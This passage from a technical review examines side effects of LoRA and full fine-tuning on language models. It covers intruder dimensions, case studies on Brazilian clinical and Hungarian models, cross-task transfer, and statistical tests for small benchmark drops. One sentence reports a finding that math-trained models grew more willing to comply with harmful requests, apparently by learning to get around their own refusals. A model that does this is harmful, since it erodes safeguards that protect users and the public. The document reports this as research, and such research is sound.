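For 82 percent of the matrices, the formula's estimate of the threshold at which intruders appeared was within a factor of two of the measured value. Assigning every matrix the median measured threshold for its adapter did equally well, at 83 percent. But the median can't be known before testing the adapter, and it can't identify which matrices are most at risk, which the formula did fairly well.

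Xie and Alanwar also tested whether the harm from a large change depends on which matrices it affects. They took the Mistral adapter at twice its trained strength and kept the change either only in the matrices predicted to be over the threshold or only in the others, with the same total size of change in both cases. They then measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. Perplexity rose from 4.9 to 9,340 with the change in the matrices over the threshold, and to 39 with it in the others. For Qwen, at four times the trained strength, the rises were much closer, at 4.2 and 2.7. Nobody would use an adapter at these strengths, so the experiment helps show where damage arises but gives little evidence of how much damage an ordinary adapter does.

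### The Brazilian clinical guidelines

*Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* has the clearest practical example of LoRA doing worse than full fine-tuning. The researchers adapted Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to 178 official clinical guidelines, which they had other language models rewrite as paraphrases, encyclopedia-style articles, and question-answer pairs. They used one of these models to make a smaller dataset and four to make a larger one of about 70 million tokens.

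The study compared full fine-tuning, LoRA, and full fine-tuning with replay. With replay, half of the training text was ordinary English web text. The target score in the table is accuracy on open questions about the guidelines. The starting model scored 27.9 percent on these. The outside tests were IFEval, Brazilian university entrance questions, and three sets of medical questions in Portuguese. Changes are in percentage points from the starting model.

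| Training data | Method | Target score | Average change on five outside tests | Change on IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One generator | Full fine-tuning | 66.3% | −1.9 | −3.9 |
| One generator | LoRA | 65.2% | −6.0 | −11.1 |
| One generator | Full fine-tuning with replay | 65.6% | −1.4 | −2.6 |
| Four generators | Full fine-tuning | 86.3% | −4.7 | −10.4 |
| Four generators | LoRA | 77.1% | −7.7 | −14.1 |
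| Four generators | Full fine-tuning with replay | 80.0% | −4.5 | −10.4 |

With one generator, LoRA and full fine-tuning learned almost the same amount, but LoRA lost about three times as much on the outside tests. The gap remains without IFEval, with an average loss over the other four tests of 4.7 points for LoRA and 1.5 for full fine-tuning. With four generators, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and still lost more on the outside tests.

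Three of the five outside tests are medical, so they are at least partly related to the training. The university entrance questions and IFEval are less related, and LoRA lost more on both. Each figure seems to come from a single training run, which matters most for the smaller gaps, such as the 3.7 points between LoRA and full fine-tuning on IFEval with four generators.

The researchers suggest that intruder dimensions explain the result, possibly because these new directions overlap with weights that matter for following instructions. This is a guess, since they did not look for intruder dimensions in the weight matrices.

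The paper also gives only one peak learning rate for this stage of training, 5 × 10⁻⁵. It does not report the rank or α of the LoRA models in the comparison, or any separate tuning of the learning rate for each method. If LoRA used the same rate, it was probably too low, since Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA's best rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. A low rate could explain why LoRA learned less, but not why it forgot more, because lower rates usually reduce forgetting. An unsuitable α or an unreported higher rate could explain the forgetting. Without those details, the comparison is good evidence that this LoRA setup did harm, but much weaker evidence about LoRA in general.

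### The Hungarian models

Osváth, Molnár and colleagues (2026, *Made in Hungary*) tested three Hungarian language models against the models they started from. Only one, Racka-4B, used LoRA. Csibi, Gortka and colleagues (2026, *Racka*) built it from Qwen3-4B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The other two are ChatPULI, based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and PULI Trio-Q Chat, based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Yang, Bánfi and colleagues (2025, *ChatPULI*) trained both on raw text and then on instructions, and they mention LoRA only for some later benchmark tests.

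The table shows percentage scores before and after adaptation, averaged over five evaluation runs. MMLU-Redux is a revised version of MMLU, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

| Test | Racka-4B (LoRA) | ChatPULI | PULI Trio-Q Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | 82.9 → 59.7 | 68.5 → 65.2 | 75.5 → 73.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 51.4 → 28.3 | 28.8 → 28.1 | 34.5 → 28.9 |
| GSM8K | 94.3 → 67.8 | 75.3 → 46.4 | 88.6 → 82.6 |
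| IFEval | 82.3 → 56.7 | 73.9 → 48.4 | 71.4 → 53.3 |
| HumanEval | 92.0 → 29.9 | 57.8 → 12.0 | 71.2 → 37.7 |

Racka-4B lost more than 20 points on every test in the table, including 62 on HumanEval. These losses are far too large to be noise, but they are hard to attribute to LoRA, because ChatPULI, which did not use LoRA, lost slightly more on GSM8K and about as much on IFEval.

Racka-4B also differs from the other two models in other ways. Csibi and colleagues added 32,000 Hungarian tokens to its vocabulary and trained some weights outside the adapter, so removing the adapter would not restore Qwen3-4B. They trained on 160 billion tokens, eight times as many as in Biderman and colleagues' longest runs. They did no instruction tuning afterwards, while both PULI chat models had some. After training on raw text, the intermediate PULI model on the Qwen branch had lost nearly all its ability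 to follow Hungarian prompts, and instruction tuning restored that ability.

Much of the loss in Racka-4B involved its written reasoning. On a Hungarian version of MMLU with reasoning turned off, it scored 42.0 percent and Qwen3-4B scored 37.1. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3-4B rose to 70.7 percent and Racka-4B fell to 34.1. Csibi and colleagues had missed this loss because they ran most of their general benchmarks in a mode that picks the most likely answer option without any reasoning. The two models' averages were almost equal, at 45.4 and 45.3.

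The Racka-4B team had expected LoRA to help prevent forgetting and cited an earlier experiment on Llama-2-7B-chat. Osváth and colleagues point out that LoRA preserved more than full fine-tuning in that experiment, but the adapted model still scored below its starting model on most measures. They think what went wrong with Racka-4B could be due to LoRA, the training data or the lack of instruction tuning afterwards, and that only further experiments could separate these causes.

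### Are these just badly tuned adapters?

A defender of adapters can reply that a sensible learning rate and α would have avoided most of this damage, and some of Shuttleworth and colleagues' own results support this. When they varied the learning rate on a single task, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning only at the higher rates, and adapters with α set to twice the rank forgot less than those with α fixed at 8.

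Xie and Alanwar's results support it too. When they halved the learning rate for Mistral, the share of matrices over the threshold fell from 91 to 27 percent, and the increase in perplexity fell from 4.71 to 1.12. The HellaSwag score recovered from 53.4 to 59.0 percent, still 3.6 points below the starting model. The score on GSM8K, the target task, didn't fall. Halving the rate for Qwen made little difference because the adapter trained at the original rate had done little damage. A learning rate can therefore be safe for one model and harmful for another of similar size.

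Li and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared six kinds of adapter. LoRA had the lowest average forgetting in 9 of 12 settings. In one of the other three, which used a small adapter on Qwen, LoRA had the highest, because the learning rate that gave the best target score was unusually high. Tuning for the target task alone can therefore make side effects worse.

The type of adapter also matters. PiSSA is a variant of LoRA that starts from the strongest directions of the original matrix. It caused the most forgetting in all 39 comparisons that Li and colleagues made on mathematics and coding at equal learning rates. Shuttleworth and colleagues had found many intruders in PiSSA models.

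Shuttleworth and colleagues answer that they used settings from earlier papers and common software, and also found intruders in models trained by other people. The tutorials for the most popular LoRA library used learning rates of 0.001 or more. This is reasonable evidence that the damage occurs outside the laboratory, but it doesn't show that LoRA must cause it. Their experiment on six successive tasks is open to the same objection, because they did not search for the settings that best preserve the earlier skills.

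The reply is strongest against the Brazilian comparison, where the LoRA settings are missing. It is hard to judge for Racka-4B because, although Csibi and colleagues followed the usual advice (a rank of 64, α at twice the rank and a learning rate of 10⁻⁴), their other changes could have caused the damage whatever the LoRA settings.

Liu and colleagues' results are the hardest to answer this way, because they tried many learning rates for both methods. They also trained GPT-2-small on mathematics, instructions and code, and measured forgetting by the loss on web text. As in their mathematics experiment on Llama-2-7B, full fine-tuning gave the better trade-off when they counted all the learning rates. Higher ranks generally came closer to full fine-tuning. GPT-2-small is tiny by current standards, and its results may not carry over to larger models, particularly for code, where Biderman and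 colleagues found LoRA's clearest advantage.

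## The case that training on one task can improve unrelated ones

Some side effects were gains, such as the rise in Qwen's score on legal questions after Rathore and colleagues trained it on medical ones. Researchers who take such gains seriously argue that tasks on different subjects can require the same skills. Writing a program and solving a word problem both require a model to keep track of quantities over several steps, so practice at one might help with the other. Training might also lead a model to use an ability it already had but seldom used, such as working through a problem before answering.

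### A matrix of adapters and tests

*Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* (Krishna, Naik and colleagues, 2025) trained nine adapters on Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model with no instruction tuning. Each adapter had a rank of 64 and learned from 10,000 examples of a single dataset. The study then tested every adapter on every task. The table shows some of the scores, in percent, with a row for each model and a column for each test. MetaMath has only training problems, so GSM8K serves as its test.

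| Adapter trained on | GSM8K | Goat | Magicoder | Flipkart | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 9.78 | 6.36 | 21.55 | 63.55 | 51.45 |
| MetaMath (mathematics problems) | 44.96 | 5.40 | 20.50 | 46.10 | 49.65 |
| Goat (arithmetic with large numbers) | 13.42 | 24.65 | 21.65 | 57.85 | 53.00 |
| Magicoder (programming) | 19.18 | 8.45 | 29.38 | 70.90 | 51.15 |
| MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 9.33 | 6.00 | 20.55 | 5.85 | 53.50 |
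| Flipkart (sentiment of shopping reviews) | 14.59 | 5.96 | 21.84 | 92.65 | 77.15 |
| IMDB (sentiment of film reviews) | 12.78 | 6.96 | 22.19 | 85.55 | 91.45 |

The programming adapter nearly doubled the GSM8K score, from 129 correct answers out of 1,319 to 253. It helped more than the Goat adapter, which was trained on arithmetic. Even the adapter for shopping reviews raised the score by almost five points. Six of the eight adapters other than MetaMath improved on the starting model.

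Transfer in the opposite direction was poor. The MetaMath adapter lowered the programming score by about a point and cut accuracy on Flipkart shopping reviews from 63.55 to 46.10 percent. Training on a similar subject did not always help either. An adapter for Amazon reviews, which are rated from one to five stars, reduced Flipkart accuracy to 39.95 percent.

### Grouping the tests

Krishna and colleagues used principal component analysis to look for patterns in the matrix. The method finds groups of tests whose scores tend to rise and fall together across the models:

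1. Rescale each test's scores so that every column has the same average and spread. This stops tests with large differences from dominating.
2. Find the weighted sum of the ten tests on which the models differ most. This is the first component.
3. Find the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variation, with its weights at right angles to the first set. Repeat for further components.
4. Name each component after whatever the tests with large positive weights have in common.

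The first four components were named reasoning, sentiment, language understanding and arithmetic with large numbers. The reasoning component gave positive weights to GSM8K, Goat, Magicoder and, unexpectedly, Flipkart. Measured on these components, the Flipkart adapter improved sentiment the most, improved reasoning and language understanding slightly, and worsened arithmetic.

The groups are a convenient description but weak evidence of underlying abilities. The analysis covered eleven models: the starting model, the nine adapted ones and a smaller Llama. The four components explain about 75 percent of the variation, about as much as four components would explain in an eleven-by-ten table of random numbers. The names were also chosen after the analysis, and other names would fit some of the groups.

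### Output length and label balance

Krishna and colleagues argue that adapters carry over statistical patterns from their training data, such as output length, and that these patterns often matter more than the data's subject. Answers in Goat are short, while those in Magicoder are closer in length to worked solutions of word problems. This could explain why the programming adapter helped more on GSM8K. Adapters trained on tasks with long answers often produced outputs with lengths between those of the starting model and those of their training data.

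Answer length can't explain all the gains. Most adapters for classification tasks left the length of written answers roughly unchanged, yet several raised the GSM8K score by about three to five points. The toxicity adapter made answers much longer but gained no more than the others. The study did not include a direct test, which would train two adapters on the same problems, one with short solutions and the other with long ones.

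An adapter can also pick up the balance of labels in its training data. About 81 percent of the Flipkart reviews are positive, 14 percent negative and 5 percent neutral. Krishna and colleagues trained a second Flipkart adapter on data in which half the reviews were negative. Its accuracy on film reviews was 57.80 percent, compared with 77.15 percent for the original adapter, and it labelled too many of them negative. They suggest that length played a part here too. Negative reviews on Flipkart tend to be longer than positive ones, so the adapter may have learned to treat any long review as negative.

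Label balance also affects how to interpret the Flipkart scores. A model that called every review positive would score about 81 percent, far above the starting model's 63.55. The film-review adapter's 85.55 may therefore owe more to answering "positive" more often than to a better understanding of shoppers' reviews. The MNLI adapter's 5.85 percent is close to the share of neutral reviews, and "neutral" is also one of the three MNLI labels, so the adapter may have given that answer nearly every time. MetaMath's 46.10 could likewise reflect a change in which label the model outputs most often, or in how it writes its answer, rather than a loss of understanding.

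Krishna and colleagues propose that classification adapters trained on reviews improved GSM8K scores by making the model better at following the grammar of word problems. Their results for MNLI and PAWS count against this. These tasks probably demand the closest attention to grammar (PAWS tests whether two sentences with mostly the same words are paraphrases), yet adapters trained on them scored slightly below the starting model on GSM8K, at 9.33 and 8.57 percent. Krishna and colleagues also mention that the helpful adapters were less likely to stop too early, which is a simpler explanation for the gains.

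### How much the gains prove

The starting model had no instruction tuning and received no solved examples in its prompt, so it may often have failed to give a usable answer to problems it could solve. Results from the smaller, 1-billion-weight Llama in the component analysis support this. With three solved examples in its prompt, it scored 14.11 percent on GSM8K, well above the 3-billion-weight starting model and almost level with the Flipkart adapter. On Flipkart, the smaller model scored 90.95 percent. A few examples in the prompt can therefore produce gains as large as most of those in the matrix, without any training. The programming adapter's gain on GSM8K is larger, but without a score for the 3-billion-weight model with solved examples, it is unclear how much of that gain would remain.

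Another language model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, compared each output with the correct answer and graded it 1 or 0. Unlike exact match, it can accept a correct answer in an unusual form, but Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that it can make errors of its own. It also can't give credit for an answer that the tested model never reached.

The paper reports no repeated training runs with different seeds. This matters because it contains conflicting scores for what appears to be the same adapter. The Amazon adapter scored 12.97 percent on GSM8K in the main matrix but 3.34 percent in a later experiment, which compared it with an adapter trained on deliberately wrong labels (4.02 percent). The gap between the two Amazon scores is larger than every GSM8K gain except the mathematics adapter's. The original Flipkart adapter's toxicity score is 49.10 in one table and 39.10 in another. The version trained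 on balanced labels scored 50.05, so balancing raised the score by either 0.95 or 10.95 points, depending on which table is correct.

### Does mathematics training transfer?

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, asked a similar question about models with extensive training in mathematics. They evaluated more than 20 open models on mathematics, on other reasoning tasks such as programming and science, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. For each group of tests they calculated the average relative gain:

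ΔR = average of (score after − score before) / score before

The transferability index compares the gain in one of the other groups with the gain in mathematics:

TI = 100 × ΔR(other group) / ΔR(mathematics)

If mathematics scores rise by 50 percent on average and the other group's scores rise by 10 percent, the index is 20. A negative index means the other group's scores fell while mathematics scores rose.

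The models' training method seemed to matter most. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce solutions from another source, often a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own solutions, and training makes the ones with correct answers more likely. On the tasks that need little reasoning, all nine supervised models in the main comparison had a negative index, while five of the six models trained with reinforcement learning had a positive one. But seven of the nine supervised models started from instruction-tuned models, which have more instruction-following ability to lose, while all six reinforcement learning models started from raw ones.

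Huan and colleagues removed this difference in a controlled experiment that trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems with each method. The supervised version learned from worked solutions by Qwen3-32B, a larger model, and the other received only a reward for correct final answers. The table shows some of the scores.

| Test | Starting model | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
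|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning raised the score on all twelve tests in the experiment, although the gain on IFEval was under one point. Supervised training helped with science and planning but lowered every score on tasks that need little reasoning. Some of these losses seem to occur because the model deliberates at length when it doesn't need to. When Huan and colleagues asked for a resignation email, the supervised model wrote thousands of repetitive tokens about how to structure its reply.

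The index summarizes these results poorly because it divides by the starting score, which gives great weight to tests on which the starting model did badly. The score on ACPBench rose from 10.7 to 65.4 with reinforcement learning, a relative gain of 511 percent, while a 15-point rise on GPQA-Diamond counts as 35 percent. The ACPBench questions were multiple-choice, so 10.7 is probably below chance, and much of the gain may come from the model learning to give a valid answer.

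For other reasoning tasks, the published index is 79.6 for reinforcement learning and 68.6 for supervised training. Recalculating it from the published scores gives 83.9 and 85.7, which puts supervised training ahead. Without ACPBench, the values would be about 15 and close to 0. On tasks that need little reasoning, reinforcement learning's index of 29.3 would fall below 5 without CoQA. The individual scores still favour reinforcement learning, but its gains outside mathematics are less uniform than the index suggests.

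Huan and colleagues don't say whether they trained adapters or all the weights, and LLaMA Factory, the software they used for supervised training, supports both. They probably used full fine-tuning, because they give no rank or α, and their learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for reinforcement learning would be very low for LoRA. Their experiment shows that training on the same mathematics problems can have opposite side effects depending on the training method, but not whether an adapter would have produced the same gains or reduced the losses.

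### When the gains appear

A later version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* attributes the transfer more specifically to on-policy training, which means training on the model's own outputs, whether the training signal comes from rewards or from supervised learning. Training a model on its own solutions pushes it less toward another model's style.

However, the gains from reinforcement learning do not always transfer well. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, 2026) found that they could disappear on tasks that require different patterns of reasoning. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics alone preserved a more balanced mix of skills than supervised training did, but produced only limited gains outside mathematics.

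In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, on Huan and colleagues' mathematics problems. On many tasks outside mathematics, one model's score rose and the other's fell. Supervised training on solutions from a Qwen model harmed Gemma on a wider range of tasks than it harmed Qwen, perhaps because the solutions were less like Gemma's own. The side effects of a dataset therefore depend on the starting model as well as the training method.

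Supervised training can also transfer if it goes on long enough. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) reproduced the weak transfer by training Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics for one epoch, then continued for eight epochs. Many scores outside mathematics fell at first, then recovered and passed the starting model's. By the end, GPQA-Diamond had risen from 44.1 to 63.3 percent, LiveCodeBench from 37.5 to 55.1, and IFEval from 64.2 to 68.9. Results were fairly stable across seeds.

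The solutions mattered as much as the amount of training. When Ren and colleagues trained on the same problems with short human-written solutions of mixed quality, the LiveCodeBench score fell to 20.4 percent and the IFEval score to 52.8.

They also trained the model on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 4, 6 and 7 can make 34, as 4 × 7 + 6. The training solutions included failed attempts, checks and restarts. After this training, the model improved from 77.8 to 91.5 percent on MATH500, from 37.5 to 43.8 on LiveCodeBench and from 44.1 to 53.0 on GPQA-Diamond. Countdown contains no science, so new scientific knowledge can't explain the gain on GPQA-Diamond's science questions. The model may have picked up a habit of searching and checking, or it may have used its existing knowledge more effectively.

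This is the best evidence that narrow training can have wide benefits, but it has limits. The model's IFEval score fell by about three points after the Countdown training, and a weaker model, InternLM2.5-20B, gained less than one point on MATH500. Training on long mathematics solutions also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Ren and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles, including their own refusals.

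### New skill or better use of an old one

A higher score can mean that the model has learned something new or that it now uses an old ability more reliably. The simplest check is to give the original model a few solved examples in the prompt, specify the answer format and allow enough output length for reasoning. If it then scores as well as the fine-tuned model, it already had the ability. A gain on BBH needs the same check.

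Repeated sampling is a stronger test. Pass@N is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. If training raises Pass@1 but the starting model solves just as many problems as the trained one in 1,024 attempts, training has probably made existing solutions more likely. Cheng and colleagues most often found that Pass@1 rose while Pass@1024 fell, especially in mathematics. On BoxNet, a puzzle that the starting Qwen model rarely solved, Pass@1 rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and Pass@1024 rose from 34.0 to 51.0 percent. The test works poorly for multiple-choice questions, since a model that guesses will eventually pick the right option.

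Even a rise in Pass@1024 doesn't prove that the model has gained a new skill. A method that works once in 10,000 attempts has only about a 10 percent chance of succeeding within 1,024 attempts. If training makes it succeed once in 1,000, that chance rises to 64 percent, even though the model could already use the method before training.

Cheng and colleagues also compared the methods Qwen used in 16 responses to each problem before and after reinforcement learning. The average number of distinct methods per problem fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7 percent of the later responses used a method absent from the starting model's 16 responses to the same problem. Some of these methods may have been new to the model, but 16 responses are too few to tell. A method that the starting model uses 5 percent of the time would be missing from all 16 responses in 44 percent of cases.

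Krishna and colleagues' programming adapter would be a good subject for these tests. If the starting model also reached about 19 percent on GSM8K when shown three solved examples, the adapter probably taught it how to respond. If the starting model still fell short with examples and many attempts per problem, the case that learning to program had improved its mathematics would be much stronger.

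## The case that many small changes are noise, and how to test one benchmark

Some of the reported side effects are differences of only a few answers. Krishna and colleagues' MNLI adapter, for example, solved six fewer of GSM8K's 1,319 problems than the starting model, and a slightly different set of problems could have reversed the result.

Sceptics argue that nobody can interpret a change of one to three points without a statistical test. Without one, a researcher who reports a 2-point drop as harm has no better grounds than another who dismisses a similar drop as harmless. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) describes the same problem with small improvements. In its experiments on classifying images and news articles, single runs and standard unpaired tests readily made gains of one or two points look significant. The stricter procedure it proposes gave no false alarms when there was no improvement.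 However, it did not confirm any small gains when only three seeds were available, so it will miss real effects too.

Some drops that look negligible turn out to be real when tested. The methods below apply to one trained adapter and one benchmark. They can show that the score changed by more than chance would explain, but not that a second training run would have the same effect.

### The standard error of one score

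Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar questions. The model has some true accuracy on the whole pool, and its score on the draw will differ from that by luck. The standard error is the typical size of the difference. For questions with only right and wrong answers, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. On a BBH subtask with 250 questions, a score of 50 percent has a standard error of 3.2 points and a score of 80 percent has one of 2.5 points. A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score will include the true accuracy about 95 percent of the time. A score of 50 percent is therefore compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 44 to 56 percent.

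The formula assumes that the questions are independent. Some benchmarks ask several questions about one passage, or translate one question into several languages, and a model that gets one of these wrong will probably get others in the group wrong too. When Miller allowed for these groups in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error became three times as large on DROP, a reading test, and almost twice as large on MGSM, which has 250 arithmetic problems, each in ten languages. In BBH, nearly all the "penguins in a table" questions refer to the same small table, so the formula may understate the uncertainty there too.

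The simplest way to compare two scores is to combine their standard errors:

SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

For two scores near 50 percent on 250 questions, the standard error of the difference is 4.5 points. The scores would have to differ by almost 9 points to be significant at the usual 5 percent level, meaning that a gap that large would appear in less than 5 percent of comparisons between equally accurate models.

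### Comparing the models question by question

That calculation is right for two models that answered different questions. An adapted model and its starting model normally answer the same ones. If the draw happens to include many hard questions, both scores fall and the difference between them hardly changes, so combining the two standard errors overstates the uncertainty. Miller recommends working with the difference on each question instead, which gives

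paired SE = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

where r is the correlation between the two models' results. If r is 0.8 in the example above, the standard error falls from 4.5 points to 2.0. This costs nothing extra as long as the researchers have kept a record of which questions each model got right.

Pairing helps more when the two models behave similarly. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) tested models before and after fine-tuning on the same 100 questions in each language. The paired standard errors were 18 to 91 percent of the unpaired ones, depending on the model.

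For right-or-wrong scoring, four counts contain everything the comparison needs:

| | Adapted model right | Adapted model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Starting model right** | both right | lost (b) |
| **Starting model wrong** | gained (c) | both wrong |

For N questions, the score changes by (c − b)/N and the flip rate is (b + c)/N. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, affect the two scores equally and provide no evidence about which model is better.

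### The exact McNemar test

The statistician Quinn McNemar published a test based on these counts in 1947. In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) adapted it to detect damage from compressing a language model or running it on different software. The test also works for adapters.

If the two models are equally accurate, a flip is as likely to be a loss as a gain, like the toss of a fair coin. The test calculates the probability of at least b losses in b + c fair tosses. This probability is the p-value, and by convention a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

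Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided test, which can detect only losses. It is more sensitive to losses than a two-sided test, but the researcher must choose it before seeing the results. Anyone who would also report a gain should use the two-sided version, which doubles the p-value.

Attia, Diab and Solorio (2026), in *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, used the two-sided test on LoRA adapters for Arabic. They trained four models on cultural questions, proverbs or poetry and checked whether learning one kind of material helped with another. After training on cultural questions, one model, Fanar-1-9B, scored 3.54 points lower on 198 proverbs in one of three evaluation runs. This was a net loss of seven questions, with a p-value of 0.039. Only eight losses and one gain fit both numbers. If each of these nine flips were equally likely to be a loss or a gain, there would be 512 equally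 likely outcomes, one with nine losses and nine with eight. The one-sided p-value is therefore 10/512, or 0.0195, and doubling it gives 0.039.

A much larger change in the same study was not significant. In one run, a Llama model trained on poetry gained 8 points on a test of 150 idioms, or a net 12 questions. For a gain of that size not to be significant, at least 32 answers must have flipped between right and wrong. A 3.5-point loss with few flips can therefore be stronger evidence of a real change than an 8-point gain with many.

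The Llama model's three runs differed only in the order of the answer options, yet its gains were 10.00, 8.00 and 2.67 points. Averaged over all four models, poetry training raised the idiom score by 2.33 points, with a 95 percent interval from 0.39 to 4.28. Most of the other changes of one to three points in the study were indistinguishable from noise. Attia and colleagues also made many comparisons, so a few of the significant results could be due to chance.

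### A BBH subtask with 250 questions

If the two models are equally accurate, the standard deviation of the change in score is

√(flip rate / N)

If 10 percent of answers flip on a 250-question benchmark, there are 25 flips, and the standard error of the accuracy change, assuming no true change, is √(0.10/250) = 0.02, or 2.0 points. With 17 losses and 8 gains, the one-sided p-value is 0.054, just above the 0.05 threshold. With 18 losses and 7 gains, it is 0.022. The smallest significant drop is a net loss of 11 questions, or 4.4 points.

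The table repeats the calculation for a flip rate of 20 percent.

| Flip rate | Flips | Standard deviation if nothing changed | Losses needed | Smallest significant drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25 | 2.0 points | 18 | 4.4 points |
| 20% | 50 | 2.8 points | 32 | 5.6 points |

These thresholds are for the one-sided test. At the lower flip rate, 18 losses are enough for a two-sided test too (p = 0.043). At the higher rate, a two-sided test needs 33 losses out of 50, a drop of 6.4 points.

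A 3-point drop on one subtask is not significant at either flip rate, but it can be if very few answers flip. For example, eight losses and no gains lower the score by only 3.2 points but have a one-sided p-value of 0.004. Any report of side effects should therefore include the flip counts with the scores.

Both flip rates are realistic. Kübler and colleagues compared compressed versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the original on BBH and found flip rates between 2.8 and 13.3 percent. A version of the base model with half its weights pruned had a flip rate of 22.2 percent. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that the paired standard error is usually about the same as the standard error of a single score. At an accuracy of 50 percent, this corresponds to a flip rate of about 25 percent. An adapted model should usually be closer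 to its starting model than two unrelated models are to each other, but long training could raise the flip rate to that level.

It also helps to report a range for the change. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* uses the standard error

√(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N

With 18 losses and 7 gains, the standard error is 1.98 points, so the 95 percent interval for the drop runs from about 0.5 to 8.3 points. The drop is statistically significant, but its true size could be anywhere from trivial to severe.

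### How many questions a small drop needs

A test that finds no drop may have had too few questions to detect one. A test's power is the probability that it detects a real drop, and researchers commonly aim for 80 percent.

The required number of questions follows from the standard deviation above. In a one-sided test at the 5 percent level, the observed drop must exceed 1.645 standard deviations. For this to happen 80 percent of the time, the true drop must be another 0.842 standard deviations larger, or 2.487 in total. If δ is the true drop and f the flip rate, both as fractions, then

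δ = 2.487 × √(f/N), so N = 6.18 × f/δ²

For a 2-point drop and a flip rate of 10 percent, N is 6.18 × 0.10/0.0004, or about 1,550 questions. This is more than the total in six BBH subtasks of the usual size. At a flip rate of 20 percent, the number doubles to about 3,100. More flips make a given drop harder to detect because they add random losses and gains.

Similarly, in Miller's planning example, a two-sided test needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference with 80 percent power, under assumptions meant to be reasonable for a typical comparison. Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions.

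On 250 questions with a flip rate of 10 percent, the formula gives only a 26 percent chance of detecting a true 2-point drop. The exact test does worse because its threshold must be a whole number of losses. If exactly 25 answers flip, it detects the drop about 15 percent of the time. The true drop would have to be about 5 points to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

When the test detects a true 2-point drop in this setting, the observed drop will usually be at least 4.4 points, more than twice the true size. A researcher who publishes only the significant subtasks will therefore tend to exaggerate the damage, even if every loss is real.

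### Detecting drops of 0.3 points

Much smaller drops are detectable on large test sets. Kübler and colleagues used 25,282 questions from six benchmarks, including BBH and IFEval. In one test, they left the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct unchanged but stored its key-value cache at 8 bits per number instead of 16. 1,241 answers changed from right to wrong, and 1,042 changed from wrong to right. The score fell by 0.79 points, but the p-value was about 0.00002.

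The same change to a 70-billion-weight Llama model, tested on 20,282 questions, produced 453 losses and 395 gains, a drop of 0.29 points with a one-sided p-value of 0.025. Kübler and colleagues base their statement that drops of 0.3 points can be detected on this result, but the evidence for this particular drop is modest. A two-sided test would give a p-value of almost exactly 0.05, and one of their two alternative ways of combining the benchmarks gave 0.076. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, accounted for 56 of the 58 net losses. On BBH, the model gained two more questions than it lost.

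The power formula supports the general claim. With 20,282 questions and this model's flip rate of 4.2 percent, the test would detect a true drop of 0.3 points about two-thirds of the time.

These results count against using any fixed threshold for harmless changes. In earlier work on compression, Dutta and colleagues described differences of up to 2 percent as negligible, a cutoff that Kübler and colleagues criticize as arbitrary. Under that cutoff, the 0.79-point drop would count as harmless even though it is almost certainly real, while a 4-point drop on a 250-question subtask would count as damage even though it could easily be luck. A p-value also doesn't show whether a real drop of 0.79 points matters.

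### The Form code model

In *LLM-Based Form Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning*, Chargeishvili (2026) trained an adapter for Form, a language particle physicists use to manipulate very long algebraic expressions. The starting model, Qwen3-8B, could write almost no working Form code. After QLoRA training at rank 16 on 4,633 examples, the model gave the exact expected output on 97.7 percent of 664 fully specified programming tasks.

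To check for side effects, Chargeishvili tested the model on three general benchmarks before and after training.

| Benchmark | Questions | Before | After | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 9,183 | 76.5% | 73.9% | about 239 questions |
| GSM8K | 200 | 92.0% | 90.5% | 3 questions |
| HumanEval | 164 | 63.4% | 62.8% | 1 question |

Chargeishvili describes the losses as "minimal degradation" and concludes that QLoRA "effectively prevents catastrophic forgetting". The study uses exact McNemar tests to compare models on the Form tasks but reports none for these three benchmarks, and the flip counts needed to run them are not available. Much can still be determined from the published scores.

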